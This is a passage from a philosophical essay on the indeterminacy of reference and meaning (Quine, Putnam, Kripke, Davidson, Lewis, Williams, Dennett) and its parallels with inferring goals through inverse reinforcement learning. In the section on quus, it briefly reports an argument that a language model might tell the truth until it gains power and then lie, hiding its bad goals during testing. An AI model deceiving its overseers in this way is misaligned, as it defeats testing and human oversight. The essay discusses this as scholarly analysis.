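so every simple sentence keeps its truth value. Sentences built with "not", "and" and "or" keep theirs because they depend only on the simple sentences. Sentences with "everyone" keep theirs because every object is a stand-in for something. With three objects, only two exchanges give every name a new referent. With ten, there are 1,334,961.

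Watching for longer doesn't help to tell the two interpretations apart. After the exchange, "is drinking coffee" applies to anyone who sits on the left of a coffee drinker. If Clara orders a coffee, Ana is now sitting on the left of a coffee drinker, so "Clara is drinking coffee" becomes true under both interpretations at the same moment. *Ontological relativity II* (2019), a course handout, describes a stranger exchange, in which each thing's stand-in is the rest of the universe.

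Someone who points at Ana and says "That's Ana" could be indicating something other than Ana, because people often point at one thing to indicate another. Quine's example is pointing at a fuel gauge to show that there is petrol in the tank. Under the exchange, "that" refers to the person on the left of the one we point at, and the sentence is still true.

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Hilary Putnam extended the argument so that sentences keep their truth values in every possible situation. His example is "A cat is on a mat". If some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree, he lets "cat" refer to cherries and "mat" to trees, so the sentence is true. If a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, the words refer to cats and mats as usual, and the sentence is still true. If no cat is on a mat, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to quarks, and the sentence is false because no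 cherry is on a quark. The actual world has cats on mats and cherries on trees, so here "cat" refers to cherries.

These definitions look contrived because they mention cats and mats. Putnam answers that someone who started with the new meanings would need equally contrived definitions for ours.

As PhilPapers' *the model theoretic argument* explains, Putnam meant the argument to discredit *metaphysical realism*, which he thought led to the absurd result that we might be talking about cherries. Metaphysical realists hold that the world is the way it is whatever we believe, so even a theory that passed every possible test could be false.

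In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) gives a version of the argument that can start from false sentences. "Clara is drinking coffee" is false, but it becomes true if we let "Clara" refer to Ben, who is drinking coffee, and change nothing else. Some interpretation makes almost any consistent theory true, as long as the world contains enough things. So if the only requirement on reference were that it make a person's theory true, nobody could be wrong about anything except how many things there are. Lewis thinks we know in advance that this conclusion is false, and that something else must therefore help to fix what words refer to.

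### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke reached a similar problem from arithmetic in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose Ana has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she says 125. A sceptic claims that by "plus" she has always meant *quus*, which Kripke defines as

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If so, she should have answered 5 to keep to what she meant before. Her earlier answers would fit both rules even if she had worked out all 3,249 sums of two whole numbers below 57. Her answer of 125 doesn't settle what she meant before, since the sceptic can say that she has changed her meaning, or that the rule she follows differs from addition only at some higher number.

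Ana might reply that she learned to add by putting two heaps together and counting the result. But the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way, so that it means counting normally unless one of the heaps had 57 or more things.

Kripke argues that we cannot explain why Ana meant addition by pointing out that she would have said 125 if asked. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so a rule that differs from addition only for those numbers fits everything she is disposed to say. People are also disposed to make mistakes. If Ana regularly forgets to carry, an account based on what she would say implies that she is correctly following some other rule. Kripke also objects more broadly that what she means is supposed to determine what she ought to answer, while a disposition only determines what she will answer.

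Defenders of dispositions can appeal to what Ana would say with unlimited time and memory. Kripke replies that nobody knows what such a person would say unless we stipulate that she would follow the rule she meant, and which rule she meant is the question at issue. Jerry Fodor thought this standard was too strict, because scientists use the ideal gas law without knowing everything that would happen if molecules had no size. Simon Blackburn added in 1984 that Ana is also disposed to check her sums and withdraw wrong answers, so her dispositions do distinguish mistakes from correct answers. This is a good reply to the point about carrying, but she may also be disposed to give up a right answer when a confident friend disagrees. The defender therefore has to say, without mentioning addition, which changes count as corrections.

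Addition is also simpler than quus. Kripke accepts that simplicity is a good reason to prefer one hypothesis to another when there is a fact about which is correct. His sceptic says that there is no such fact about what Ana meant, so simplicity cannot be evidence for it. An appeal to simplicity therefore answers someone who claims only that the evidence is insufficient, but not someone who claims that the meaning is indeterminate. It would answer both if simplicity were part of what makes an interpretation correct, instead of a sign that it is correct.

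Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts that nothing about Ana on her own makes it true that she means addition. Other people say she means addition when her answers agree with theirs, and saying this is useful even though it describes no fact of the kind the sceptic asked for. Critics point out that a whole community has also done only finitely many sums, so the sceptic can ask the same question about the community.

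### Charity

In 1973 Donald Davidson described how an interpreter could begin with only the sentences a speaker accepts as true and the circumstances in which she accepts them. What Ana says depends on what she believes and what her words mean. If she looks into a teapot and says "There's some coffee left", she may have mistaken the tea for coffee, or she may use "coffee" for tea. Under Davidson's *principle of charity*, the interpreter should choose meanings that make Ana mostly right. He thought this was unavoidable, because someone who seemed wrong about nearly everything to do with coffee would probably not be talking about coffee.

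Interpreting people so that as many of their beliefs as possible are true can give the wrong result. Richard Grandy imagined a guest who arrives at a party, sees a man drinking water from a martini glass, and says that the man with the martini is a philosopher. The man he sees is not a philosopher, but the only person actually drinking a martini is a philosopher out in the garden, whom the guest has never seen. An interpreter who wanted the guest's belief to be true would wrongly say that it was about the man in the garden. Grandy proposed instead that we attribute to people the beliefs we would expect them to have in their position, including mistaken ones.

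Neither principle rules out the exchange at the round table. Every sentence keeps its truth value, so Ana is right and wrong about the same things. Davidson accepted this. He compared the different interpretations to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. There is no fact about whether a warm day is really 20 or really 68, and we don't need one. For Davidson, the facts about meaning are facts about when whole sentences are true, and assigning referents to words is just a way of keeping track of them. This works well as a theory of whole sentences, but people who think that Ana's name has a special connection to Ana will feel that he has given up on explaining that connection.

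In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis asked what is determined by all the physical facts about a person, including those about his brain and his past. On his account, the right interpretation gives the person roughly the beliefs and desires he ought to have, given his life so far. It must also make sense of his actions in terms of those beliefs and desires, make him mostly truthful, and give his language a reasonably simple grammar. Lewis was asking what makes an interpretation correct, so his answer doesn't depend on whether any observer could discover all these facts.

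Lewis said that if anyone proved that two very different interpretations met all his requirements perfectly, he would take this as proof that he had missed a requirement. He admitted that this was an article of faith. Putnam's argument later challenged it, because the exchanged interpretation seems to meet every requirement except perhaps simplicity.

### How words combine

Gareth Evans (1975) objected in *Identity and Predication* that Quine had looked at too few sentences. Suppose a brown rabbit with one white foot appears, and the speaker denies that it is a white gavagai. If "gavagai" referred to rabbit parts and the speaker's colour word meant "white", he should agree, because the foot is a white rabbit part. The linguist can keep the rabbit-part translation by taking the colour word to mean "part of a white animal", but the speaker also uses that word of eggs and huts. The linguist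 then has to translate it as "part of a white thing", where "thing" means a whole rabbit, egg or hut, but never a foot.

Evans held that a word refers to parts only if the differences between one part and another matter somewhere in the language. If the speaker never says anything that depends on where one part ends and the next begins, an interpreter has no reason to mention parts. Evans assumed that a theory of reference should explain how speakers understand new combinations of words, by finding one contribution that each word makes wherever it appears. The theory that "gavagai" refers to rabbits does this directly.

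A defender of Quine can reply by making the changes uniform. The exchange at the table changes every name and every predicate in the same way, so it still predicts the meaning of new combinations, but only by working out the usual referent and then moving one seat to the left. Evans's supporters can fairly object that this extra step explains nothing about how anyone speaks. Quine could agree and say that leaving the step out makes a translation more convenient but no more true. So the objection refutes Quine only if what a word refers to depends partly on the best explanation of how people understand sentences.

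### Causes and functions

Many philosophers think a name refers to whoever is at the start of the right causal chain. Ana's parents named her, other people learned the name from them, and the neighbour learned it from those people. The person on her left at the café is not part of this chain. Kripke had defended this view of names in lectures in 1970, and Putnam had himself argued that what "water" refers to depends partly on the stuff in the speaker's surroundings.

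Putnam replied that the causal account is "just more theory", because the word "causes" also has to be interpreted. We can exchange its referents along with those of all the other words, and the sentence "'Ana' refers to the person who caused us to use it" will still be true.

Lewis answers that this misunderstands the proposal. A causal theorist requires the referent itself to be at the start of the causal chain, not just that the sentence about causal chains come out true. A bolt keeps a door shut whatever the word "bolt" refers to. Lewis adds that a sceptic can never lose the debate, because he can always ask how the words of the latest answer get their reference, but this doesn't show that the answer is wrong. He thinks the objection is tempting because we suppose that people fix reference entirely by their own intentions. If they did, any further constraint would be something they had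 thought or said, and so would need interpreting too. Lewis concludes that reference depends partly on facts that nobody chose.

If causal theorists are right, a name can refer to one particular person even when the available evidence doesn't show which. Two babies in the same family might have been given the same name in 1650, and all the records might be lost. A letter that mentions one of them would still be about the one whose naming led to that use of the name.

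The causal answer rules out cherries and the person on the left, but it does much less to settle whether "Gavagai" refers to rabbits. When a rabbit causes someone to say "Gavagai", a stage of the rabbit and the parts that reflect light into the speaker's eyes also cause it. Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny, who favour causal theories, call this the *qua problem*, because the speaker has to name the thing *as* a rabbit and not as something else. Explaining what it means to name something as a rabbit seems to require thoughts that already refer.

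Mistakes are also a problem for the view that a word refers to whatever causes people to use it. If a hare at dusk causes Ana to say "rabbit", the view implies that the word refers to rabbits and to hares at dusk, so she wasn't mistaken. Fodor proposed that hares cause people to say "rabbit" only because rabbits do, whereas rabbits would cause it even if hares didn't. His critics ask why the dependence runs that way, and suspect it is because the word already means "rabbit".

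*Teleological* theories are attempts to explain mistakes by appeal to function. In Ruth Millikan's 1984 account, a sign stands for whatever had to be present for past uses of the sign to help its users, and so lead them to keep using it. A heart that stops beating still has the function of pumping blood. Similarly, a word that someone mistakenly applies to a hare can still have the function of indicating rabbits, because its success with rabbits explains why people kept using it.

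Fodor objected that selection doesn't distinguish between things that always occur together. A frog snaps at any small dark thing that moves past it. In its pond nearly all such things are flies, and flies are food, so the frog's ancestors would have done equally well by detecting small dark moving things, flies or food. Millikan answers that the frog's internal signal stands for food, since food is what the frog needs when it swallows. Karen Neander thought it stood for small dark moving things, because those are what the frog's visual system evolved to respond to. Each has a principle for choosing, but their disagreement suggests that an appeal to selection alone is too vague to settle reference. Selection also leaves Quine's case open, because every past occasion that involved a useful rabbit also involved a useful stage of that rabbit.

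### Natural referents

Lewis thinks the missing constraint comes from the things that words refer to. Developing a proposal by G. H. Merrill, he argues that some things and classes are better candidates for reference because they follow real similarities and differences in nature. Silver objects have more in common than green ones, and green objects have more in common than *grue* ones. Nelson Goodman invented the class of grue things, which contains green things first examined before a certain date and blue things that were not. Most classes are much worse candidates than this, because their members have nothing in common at all.

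Lewis measures a class's naturalness by how easily one could define it from the basic properties that physicists discover, such as mass and charge. The class of cats needs a very long definition, but a random collection of objects needs a far longer one. The correct interpretation best balances giving words natural referents with making what people say true. A word can still refer to something unnatural if there is good reason, as "grue" does. In 1983, Lewis suggested that this also answers Kripke's sceptic, because addition is a more natural rule than quus.

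This view makes simplicity, or something close to it, part of what fixes meaning, so it avoids Kripke's complaint that simplicity can only help us choose between hypotheses about a fact we have already found. But it assumes that nature has such divisions whether or not anyone cares about them. Putnam called this "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". Lewis accepted the comparison with the medievals, and replied that anyone who takes physics at face value already believes that some properties are more basic than others.

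J. R. G. Williams raised a more technical worry in 2007. If the definition of "cat" in terms of the basic properties is long enough, a bizarre interpretation of the whole language, such as one on which our words refer to numbers, might need shorter definitions overall and still make everything we say true. Lewis would then have to count the bizarre interpretation as the correct one or measure naturalness in some other way.

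Lewis also concedes that rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts are hardly less natural than rabbits, if at all. His answer is therefore strong against cherries and quus but weak against Quine's original example, where Evans's objection is strongest. Lewis isn't troubled by a little indeterminacy, and cites Hartry Field's example of the word "mass" in Newton's physics. Relativity has two quantities that each fit part of what Newton said about mass, and there may be no fact about which of them he meant. But these two quantities are closely related, unlike cats and cherries.

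### Making the speaker reasonable

In *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020), Williams explains thought first and then language. He uses a teleological account to say what a person perceives and what she is trying to do with her body. On his view, the correct interpretation of her other thoughts is the one that makes her most reasonable, given what she has perceived and done. This requires more than consistency, because a person who believes that the world began last Tuesday, and that all memories of earlier times are false, may be consistent without being reasonable.

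Williams illustrates the difference with an interpretation on which Ana has ordinary beliefs about everything that could ever affect her, but believes that nothing else exists. This interpretation makes as much sense of her actions as the usual one, because things that could never affect her make no difference to what she does. If consistency were enough, the two interpretations would be equally good. But Williams can reject this one because nothing Ana has seen gives her any reason to think that only the things that could affect her exist.

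Williams can also explain why naturalness matters. If Ana has seen many emeralds, all of them green, she can reasonably expect the next one to be green. If we interpreted her thought as being about grue, she would expect the emeralds she examines after the date to be blue, without any reason. Natural classes are better referents because they make people's inferences reasonable, so he doesn't have to add naturalness as a separate rule. A similar argument might work for quus. Ana believes that adding one to any whole number gives a larger number. If the operation she meant by "adding" changed at some enormous number she had never thought about, this belief would be false, and she would have no grounds for it.

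Williams's account requires facts about what is reasonable that don't depend on how we interpret people. Someone who thinks "reasonable" just means "like us" will say Williams has described how we choose interpretations, not what makes them true. Williams also has to allow for people who really are unreasonable. He can say that the best overall interpretation of a person may still attribute some superstition or prejudice to them, but then he needs to say how much unreasonableness an interpretation can attribute and still be the best.

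Even perfect reasonableness may not rule out the exchange at the table. "Ana is drinking coffee" is true in the same situations with or without the exchange, so any evidence for one reading is equally evidence for the other. A defender of Williams can respond by looking at the parts of the thought. When Ana looks at Ben and thinks "he is drinking coffee", what she sees gives her a reason to believe something about Ben, not about Clara on his left. This seems a good answer for people at a table, but it is less clear for the rabbit, because anyone looking at a rabbit is also looking at a stage of it and at an ear.

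## Is inferring goals the same problem as fixing reference?

Quine's linguist and Ana's neighbour both watch what someone does and find that several explanations fit. David Lewis treated their tasks as parts of one problem. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Lewis's aim of working out together a man's beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. *Word and Object* and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) each cover part of this problem. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) explicitly links it to statistics, describing Quine's indeterminacy of translation as a failure of identification.

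The four closer comparisons below are not from published work, except for the points credited to an author. Each comparison holds only in part.

### Exchanged referents and shaped rewards

At the round table, replacing each person with whoever sat on their left changed what every word referred to, but every true sentence stayed true. Potential shaping changed the reward for each of Ben's steps but not his best route. In both cases two changes cancel. The replacement shifts what the name and the predicate refer to by one seat each, and shaping adds an amount when Ben arrives somewhere and subtracts it when he moves on.

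A change of circumstances can expose shaping. The explanations that Ben likes being at the café and that he likes setting out for it predicted the same behaviour when the road was clear, but different behaviour when floods often turned him back. Nothing that happened at the table would separate the two readings of "Ana is drinking coffee" in this way.

Shaping would still fit Ben's behaviour after the flood if the neighbour could lower the reward for setting out to match Ben's smaller chance of arriving. He can't, because he assumes that a flood doesn't change what Ben wants. (If he recorded a separate reward for each outcome, the average would fall without his changing any of them, and he would need a change in Ben's patience to detect the shaping.) The corresponding requirement for reference is that words keep their meanings. The exchange already meets it, because "Ana" refers to Ben every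 day and "is drinking coffee" always applies to whoever sits on a coffee drinker's left.

The same exchange can be made with goals. The neighbour could replace every place and object with a stand-in, both in his account of what Ana wants and believes and in his own map of the town. His predictions and his help would stay the same, since he would still hand the same cup to the same woman. *Yet another way to think about the alignment problem* included a paragraph about Quine that was removed after a reader objected that this kind of indeterminacy has no effect on how anyone behaves. The reader seems right to me when the exchange is complete.

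A partial exchange can do harm. Suppose the neighbour swaps coffee and quiet in Ana's wants and beliefs but doesn't change his own map. On this account, Ana wants quiet and wrongly believes that the café is the quiet place. This explains her walks just as well, but a friend who accepted it would take her to the library even though she wants coffee.

### Quus, and coffee or company

What Ana did in the mornings fitted both wanting coffee and wanting company, just as her past sums fitted both plus and quus. Once Ben moved, the neighbour could tell which she wanted. Ana's answer of 125 rules out quus, but the sceptic can then pick another rule that differs from addition at some higher number.

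But a sceptic could do the same with goals, by suggesting that Ana wants coffee until 2040 and company after that. Marcus Arvan gives a similar example about language models in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, a January 2025 opinion article in Scientific American. He compares the goal of telling people the truth with the goal of telling them the truth until the model gains power at the start of 2026 and lying after that. That date has passed, but a later one would work as well. Arvan concludes that no test can show which goal a model has learned.

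If this argument relies only on the dates, it proves too much, because it would also rule out predicting that a kettle will boil tomorrow. Arvan also makes a separate argument, which doesn't apply to kettles, that a model with bad goals would have a reason to hide them during testing.

The neighbour succeeded because he assumed that there were only two unknown weights and that they were the same every morning. Amin and Singh's experimenter also relied on each state having one fixed reward. If rewards could change on any date, every new day would add new unknowns, and the observer could never identify them all.

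Even so, the two cases differ in whether there is a fact that settles the answer. Before Ben moved, it was already true that Ana would go to the café less often if he did. Kripke's sceptic denies that any similar fact settles what she means by "plus". But a goal that differed from wanting coffee only in situations nobody could live to reach would be as hard to identify as a rule that differed from addition only for numbers too long to read.

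### Charity and rationality

An interpreter has to separate what Ana believes from what her words mean, just as an observer has to separate what she wants from how she chooses. In both cases, a mistake about one can hide a mistake about the other, so the interpreter and the observer each have to start with an assumption. Davidson assumed that people are mostly right, and most researchers in inverse reinforcement learning assume that people mostly do what gets them what they want.

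Neither assumption rules out every absurd explanation. Even if we assume that Ben is rational, we can still give the degenerate explanation that he wants to take exactly the steps he takes. Williams considered a similar interpretation of Ana, in which she believes that nothing exists except what can affect her. He could reject it because Ana has no reason to believe this. To reject the explanation of Ben's steps, an observer needs some view about which wants are reasonable.

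Dennett (1981) takes such a view in *True Believers*, where his rule is to attribute to people the desires they ought to have, beginning with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. A bizarre or harmful desire needs a special explanation of how the person came to have it. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), this rule would amount to a prior over reward functions.

Assuming rationality and assuming charity can't replace each other. When Ana relied on an old timetable, she was rational but wrong about when the library was open. Someone who infers goals from actions therefore needs to assume something like charity as well as rationality, or he will mistake her errors for wants.

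Inferring goals and fixing reference also both need a suitable subject. *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024) points out that Quine and Davidson's method requires whatever we interpret to have beliefs and desires, act rationally or know things. The method may not work on a machine that doesn't.

### Naturalness and simplicity

When several candidates fit the evidence equally well, Lewis preferred interpretations on which words refer to natural things, and many programmers prefer simple reward functions. Lewis extended his preference to goals in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*. He thought we should take someone to want a long life, rather than to want a long life unless they were born on a Monday and, in that case, a life lasting an even number of weeks.

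For Lewis, naturalness is part of what makes an interpretation correct, so there is no separate fact that a ranking by naturalness could fail to match. Williams (2005) argues that this proposal is not ad hoc, although he finds severe limitations in it. But a programmer who penalises complicated reward functions usually assumes that the person already has a goal and that it is probably simple. This claim about people needs evidence, which the person's behaviour in the observed situations can't provide because all the candidate goals fit it.

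Each ranking also depends on a choice of basic vocabulary. Under a penalty on large weights, the split of credit between coffee and company depended partly on the number the neighbour wrote down for Ben's presence. Lewis could say that mass and charge are among nature's basic properties, but company has no natural unit. We also can't use either ranking to decide whether Ana likes coffee or hates it, because the two are about equally simple and natural.

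### Who decides what a goal can be about?

Quine's linguist had to work out what kind of thing "gavagai" referred to. The neighbour didn't have to do this for Ana's goal, because he began with a list that contained a café, a library, coffee and Ben. IRL also takes its states and features as given, so the analyst has decided what the person could want before the algorithm starts.

A forum post called *ISO* describes what might happen if nobody made this decision. Suppose we point a machine at some people and tell it to work out what they want. It could conclude that they want friendship, challenge and status, or that they are trying to make as many copies of their genes as possible, increase the disorder of the universe, or minimise physical *action*. (Action is a quantity physicists calculate for the path of a moving body. Roughly, the laws of motion say that bodies follow the path with the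 least action.) The author asks what data could show the machine that we were pointing at people and not at the atoms they are made of.

These answers fail in different ways. Gene copying is a testable hypothesis, and people who use contraception are evidence against it unless we also suppose that they are bad at getting what they want. No behaviour could count against least action, because Ana's body obeys the laws of motion whatever she does. Least action is also useless to anyone who wants to help her, because her atoms would still obey those laws if she were miserable or dead.

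One participant in the discussion replies that the programmer settles the question by choosing the inputs. If the data are a car's positions over time, and the reward function can depend only on things like speed and distance, then most of the variation in the data comes from the driver's choices, so the algorithm doesn't need to distinguish a driver from an atom. Another participant accepts this for narrow tasks such as driving, but not for learning what people want in general, because nobody can list the relevant features in advance.

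According to the post, enough data will outweigh any penalty on complicated models that might keep the machine from modelling Ana as atoms. Suppose a physical model takes 1,000 more binary digits to describe than the noisy-choice model, and each digit halves its prior probability. If the physical model predicts Ana's destination perfectly every morning, it gains an average of about 0.53 digits a morning on a model that gives her an 88% chance of going to the café. It would overtake that model after about 1,900 mornings, or a little over five years. A real physical model would need vastly more digits, but a film of her every movement would also provide evidence much faster than one choice a day.

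An analyst who picks the right level can still use concepts that the person lacks. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a woman who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she could reach by walking through an unlocked building, but she thinks of all buildings as obstacles, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes that she sees the town as he does will conclude that she prefers fast food.

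They simulated this with walkers on three grids, some of whom didn't realise they could pass through gaps in the blocks. One such walker could reach her favourite goal on only one of the grids and went to the other goal on the remaining two. A standard IRL method confidently inferred the wrong favourite. A method that inferred the walker's understanding of the grid along with her rewards inferred the correct one. The 100 people who watched the same routes also took the walker's understanding into account.

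The size of the possible error grows quickly with patience. Rane and colleagues use a bound on how much worse a policy can be when the observer ignores the person's simplified picture of the world:

$$\frac{\gamma\,|R|^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\max_{s,a}\big\lVert P(\cdot \mid s,a) - \tilde P(\cdot \mid s,a)\big\rVert_1$$

Here $|R|^{\max}$ is the largest reward or penalty, $P$ gives the true transition probabilities, and $\tilde P$ gives the ones the person plans with. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a largest reward of 1, the bound is 90 times the greatest difference between $P$ and $\tilde P$. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is 9,900 times that difference.

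The researchers still specified the possibilities that the better method could distinguish, which were that a walker noticed the gaps or did not. If she had been avoiding the gaps out of superstition, the method could not have detected this.

### The intentional stance

One participant in the *ISO* discussion thought the best name for the problem was "implementing the intentional stance". The phrase comes from Daniel Dennett, who distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. We take the *physical stance* when we predict from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. We take the *design stance* when we assume that it will work as designed, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. We take the *intentional stance* when we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predict that it will act accordingly.

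Dennett imagines Martians who can predict everything we do from the physics of our particles. They can foresee every finger movement a stockbroker makes when he orders 500 shares. But they have missed a real pattern unless they also see that countless other movements, or even another person's phone call, would have had the same effect on the market. An ordinary person who overhears a woman on the phone asking her husband to buy wine on his way home can predict that a car will soon arrive with a bottle in it. The Martians need an enormous calculation to predict the same thing.

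This gives the neighbour a reason to describe Ana in terms of coffee and friendship. She may reach the café by the main street, by the back lane or on a bicycle, and these trips have little in common physically. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* makes this kind of variety a condition for talking about goals. We are entitled to say that an animal wants food when it looks for food in many different ways and no single mechanical explanation covers just those cases. Least action does not meet this condition because it applies equally to Ana, her coat and the pavement.

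Dennett also considers a lectern that supposedly believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. The lectern behaves as this predicts, but we already knew it would stay put, and we chose its beliefs and desires to match. The "goal" the neighbour got by taking the logarithm of Ana's policy is empty in much the same way.

Dennett's thermostat is a better case, and it connects reference with goals. We can say that it wants the room to be warmer, but the same device could control the water level in a tank, so nothing about it makes its "desire" a desire for warmth. If we give it a camera that recognises shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the ability to shop for fuel, each addition leaves fewer other jobs it could do without being rebuilt, and so fewer things its internal states could be about. Eventually only one interpretation is left in practice,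 though Dennett says that others always remain possible in principle.

New environments similarly reduced the number of reward functions that fitted Ana's behaviour. But Cao and colleagues could prove that only a constant was left undetermined, because they took the meaning of each state for granted. Dennett doesn't, so he can't promise a unique answer.

Someone taking the intentional stance still has to choose a level of description. Dennett's *Real Patterns* illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. A large enough pattern of cells could play chess. We could predict its future cell by cell without error, or we could work out the best chess move, which takes far less effort but leads to a few mistakes. Which is better depends on how much time we have and how serious errors would be. A programmer who writes "café" and "library"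 into the list of states has already made this kind of choice.

### Does a person have one true goal?

Suppose the neighbour has watched Ana for years, in many places, and still can't decide whether she wants to study and is easily tempted, or wants coffee and only likes to talk about studying. What this failure means depends on whether there is a fact about her goal for him to discover.

Realists about preference think there is. Jerry Fodor held a strong version of this view. As Dennett describes it, a precise process in the brain produces our behaviour, and various kinds of noise partly hide that process. The noisy-choice model similarly adds noise to an exact reward function. If Fodor is right, the neighbour's problem is underdetermination, and the place to look for more evidence is in Ana's brain. Quine and Davidson limited their interpreters to behaviour, but Chalmers notes that approaches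 like theirs have gradually lost favour to ones like Lewis's, which allow interpreters to use all the physical facts. The neighbour would still have to work out which brain states were wants, as the poker example showed.

Some reward functions differ only in their units, as Davidson's temperature scales do, so a realist doesn't have to believe that only one is true. The realist claims only that there is a fact about whether the person's desire to study is stronger than her desire for coffee.

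Interpretationists think a person wants whatever the best interpretation attributes to her. In *Radical Interpretation PS*, Lewis writes that the best scheme of interpretation is "ipso facto correct". He judges a scheme by how well it works for everyone of the same kind, both as they are and as they might have been, so the correct account of Ana might not be the one that fits her best. On this view, the neighbour may not have found the best interpretation yet. But if two interpretations are equally good given all the facts, there is no further fact about what Ana wants.

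Dennett thinks such ties are possible and matter more than Davidson believed. He imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella. Both predict her behaviour well over the long run, but they disagree about particular occasions, and each treats his own failures as noise. Dennett says that if there is no pattern in who turns out to be right, no deeper fact makes either interpretation the correct one. He rejects the comparison with temperature scales because switching between Celsius and Fahrenheit never changes a forecast.

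A statistician might reply that exact ties are rare, and that even in a tie we could predict better by averaging the two sets of probabilities. The average would have a lower log loss than either set, but it would not describe a woman with any particular set of wants. Averaging would therefore improve our predictions without identifying her goal.

Dennett thinks that when people deceive themselves or hold contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact about exactly what they want, but there is an objective fact about when and why this indeterminacy arises. In 1981 he thought that radically different interpretations of a human being were a negligible problem in practice. Curry (2020), in *Interpretivism and norms*, argues that interpretationists should accept more indeterminacy, because people use different standards when they attribute beliefs to each other. If the same is true of desires, Ana's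 strict aunt and her easygoing friend could disagree about what she wants without either being mistaken.

*Is intentional ascription intrinsically normative?* challenges Dennett to explain why we can't do without talk of beliefs and desires if there are none for it to refer to. He can answer that it refers to real patterns in behaviour. A realist will then ask what produces the patterns, and Dennett thinks that many small processes could produce them together, with no single process containing the goal.

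Many psychologists give a third answer, that people often construct their preferences when asked for them. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets. In a typical pair, one bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the other a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both bets were worth just under $4 on average. In one experiment, 73% of the 173 participants put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one.

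No single ranking of the bets explains both the choices and the prices. An observer who saw only the choices, or only the prices, could fit a reward function to them without noticing a problem. If people have no settled preference until someone asks, the observer has not discovered what they wanted beforehand, and more data of the same kind would only make the observer more confident. Asking in several ways is useful because it shows which answers stay the same.

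This can't be true of everything people want, since nobody has to work out on the spot whether they would like to be burned. But it is plausible for choices they rarely face, such as whether Ana would prefer coffee without Ben or Ben without coffee. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues more generally against treating preferences as basic. If friendship and study matter to Ana in ways she can't compare, a reward function that gives each a number will contain a comparison she has never made.

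Language can make wants look more definite than they were. To get what we want, we often have to say something more specific than we had in mind, as when Dennett's imagined customer asks for some baked beans and the waiter replies, "Yes sir. How many?" Once we have said it, we have a reason to stick to it. If Ana tells the neighbour that she would choose the coffee, she may later choose it partly because she said so. He would then take her choice as proof that she had wanted the coffee all along.
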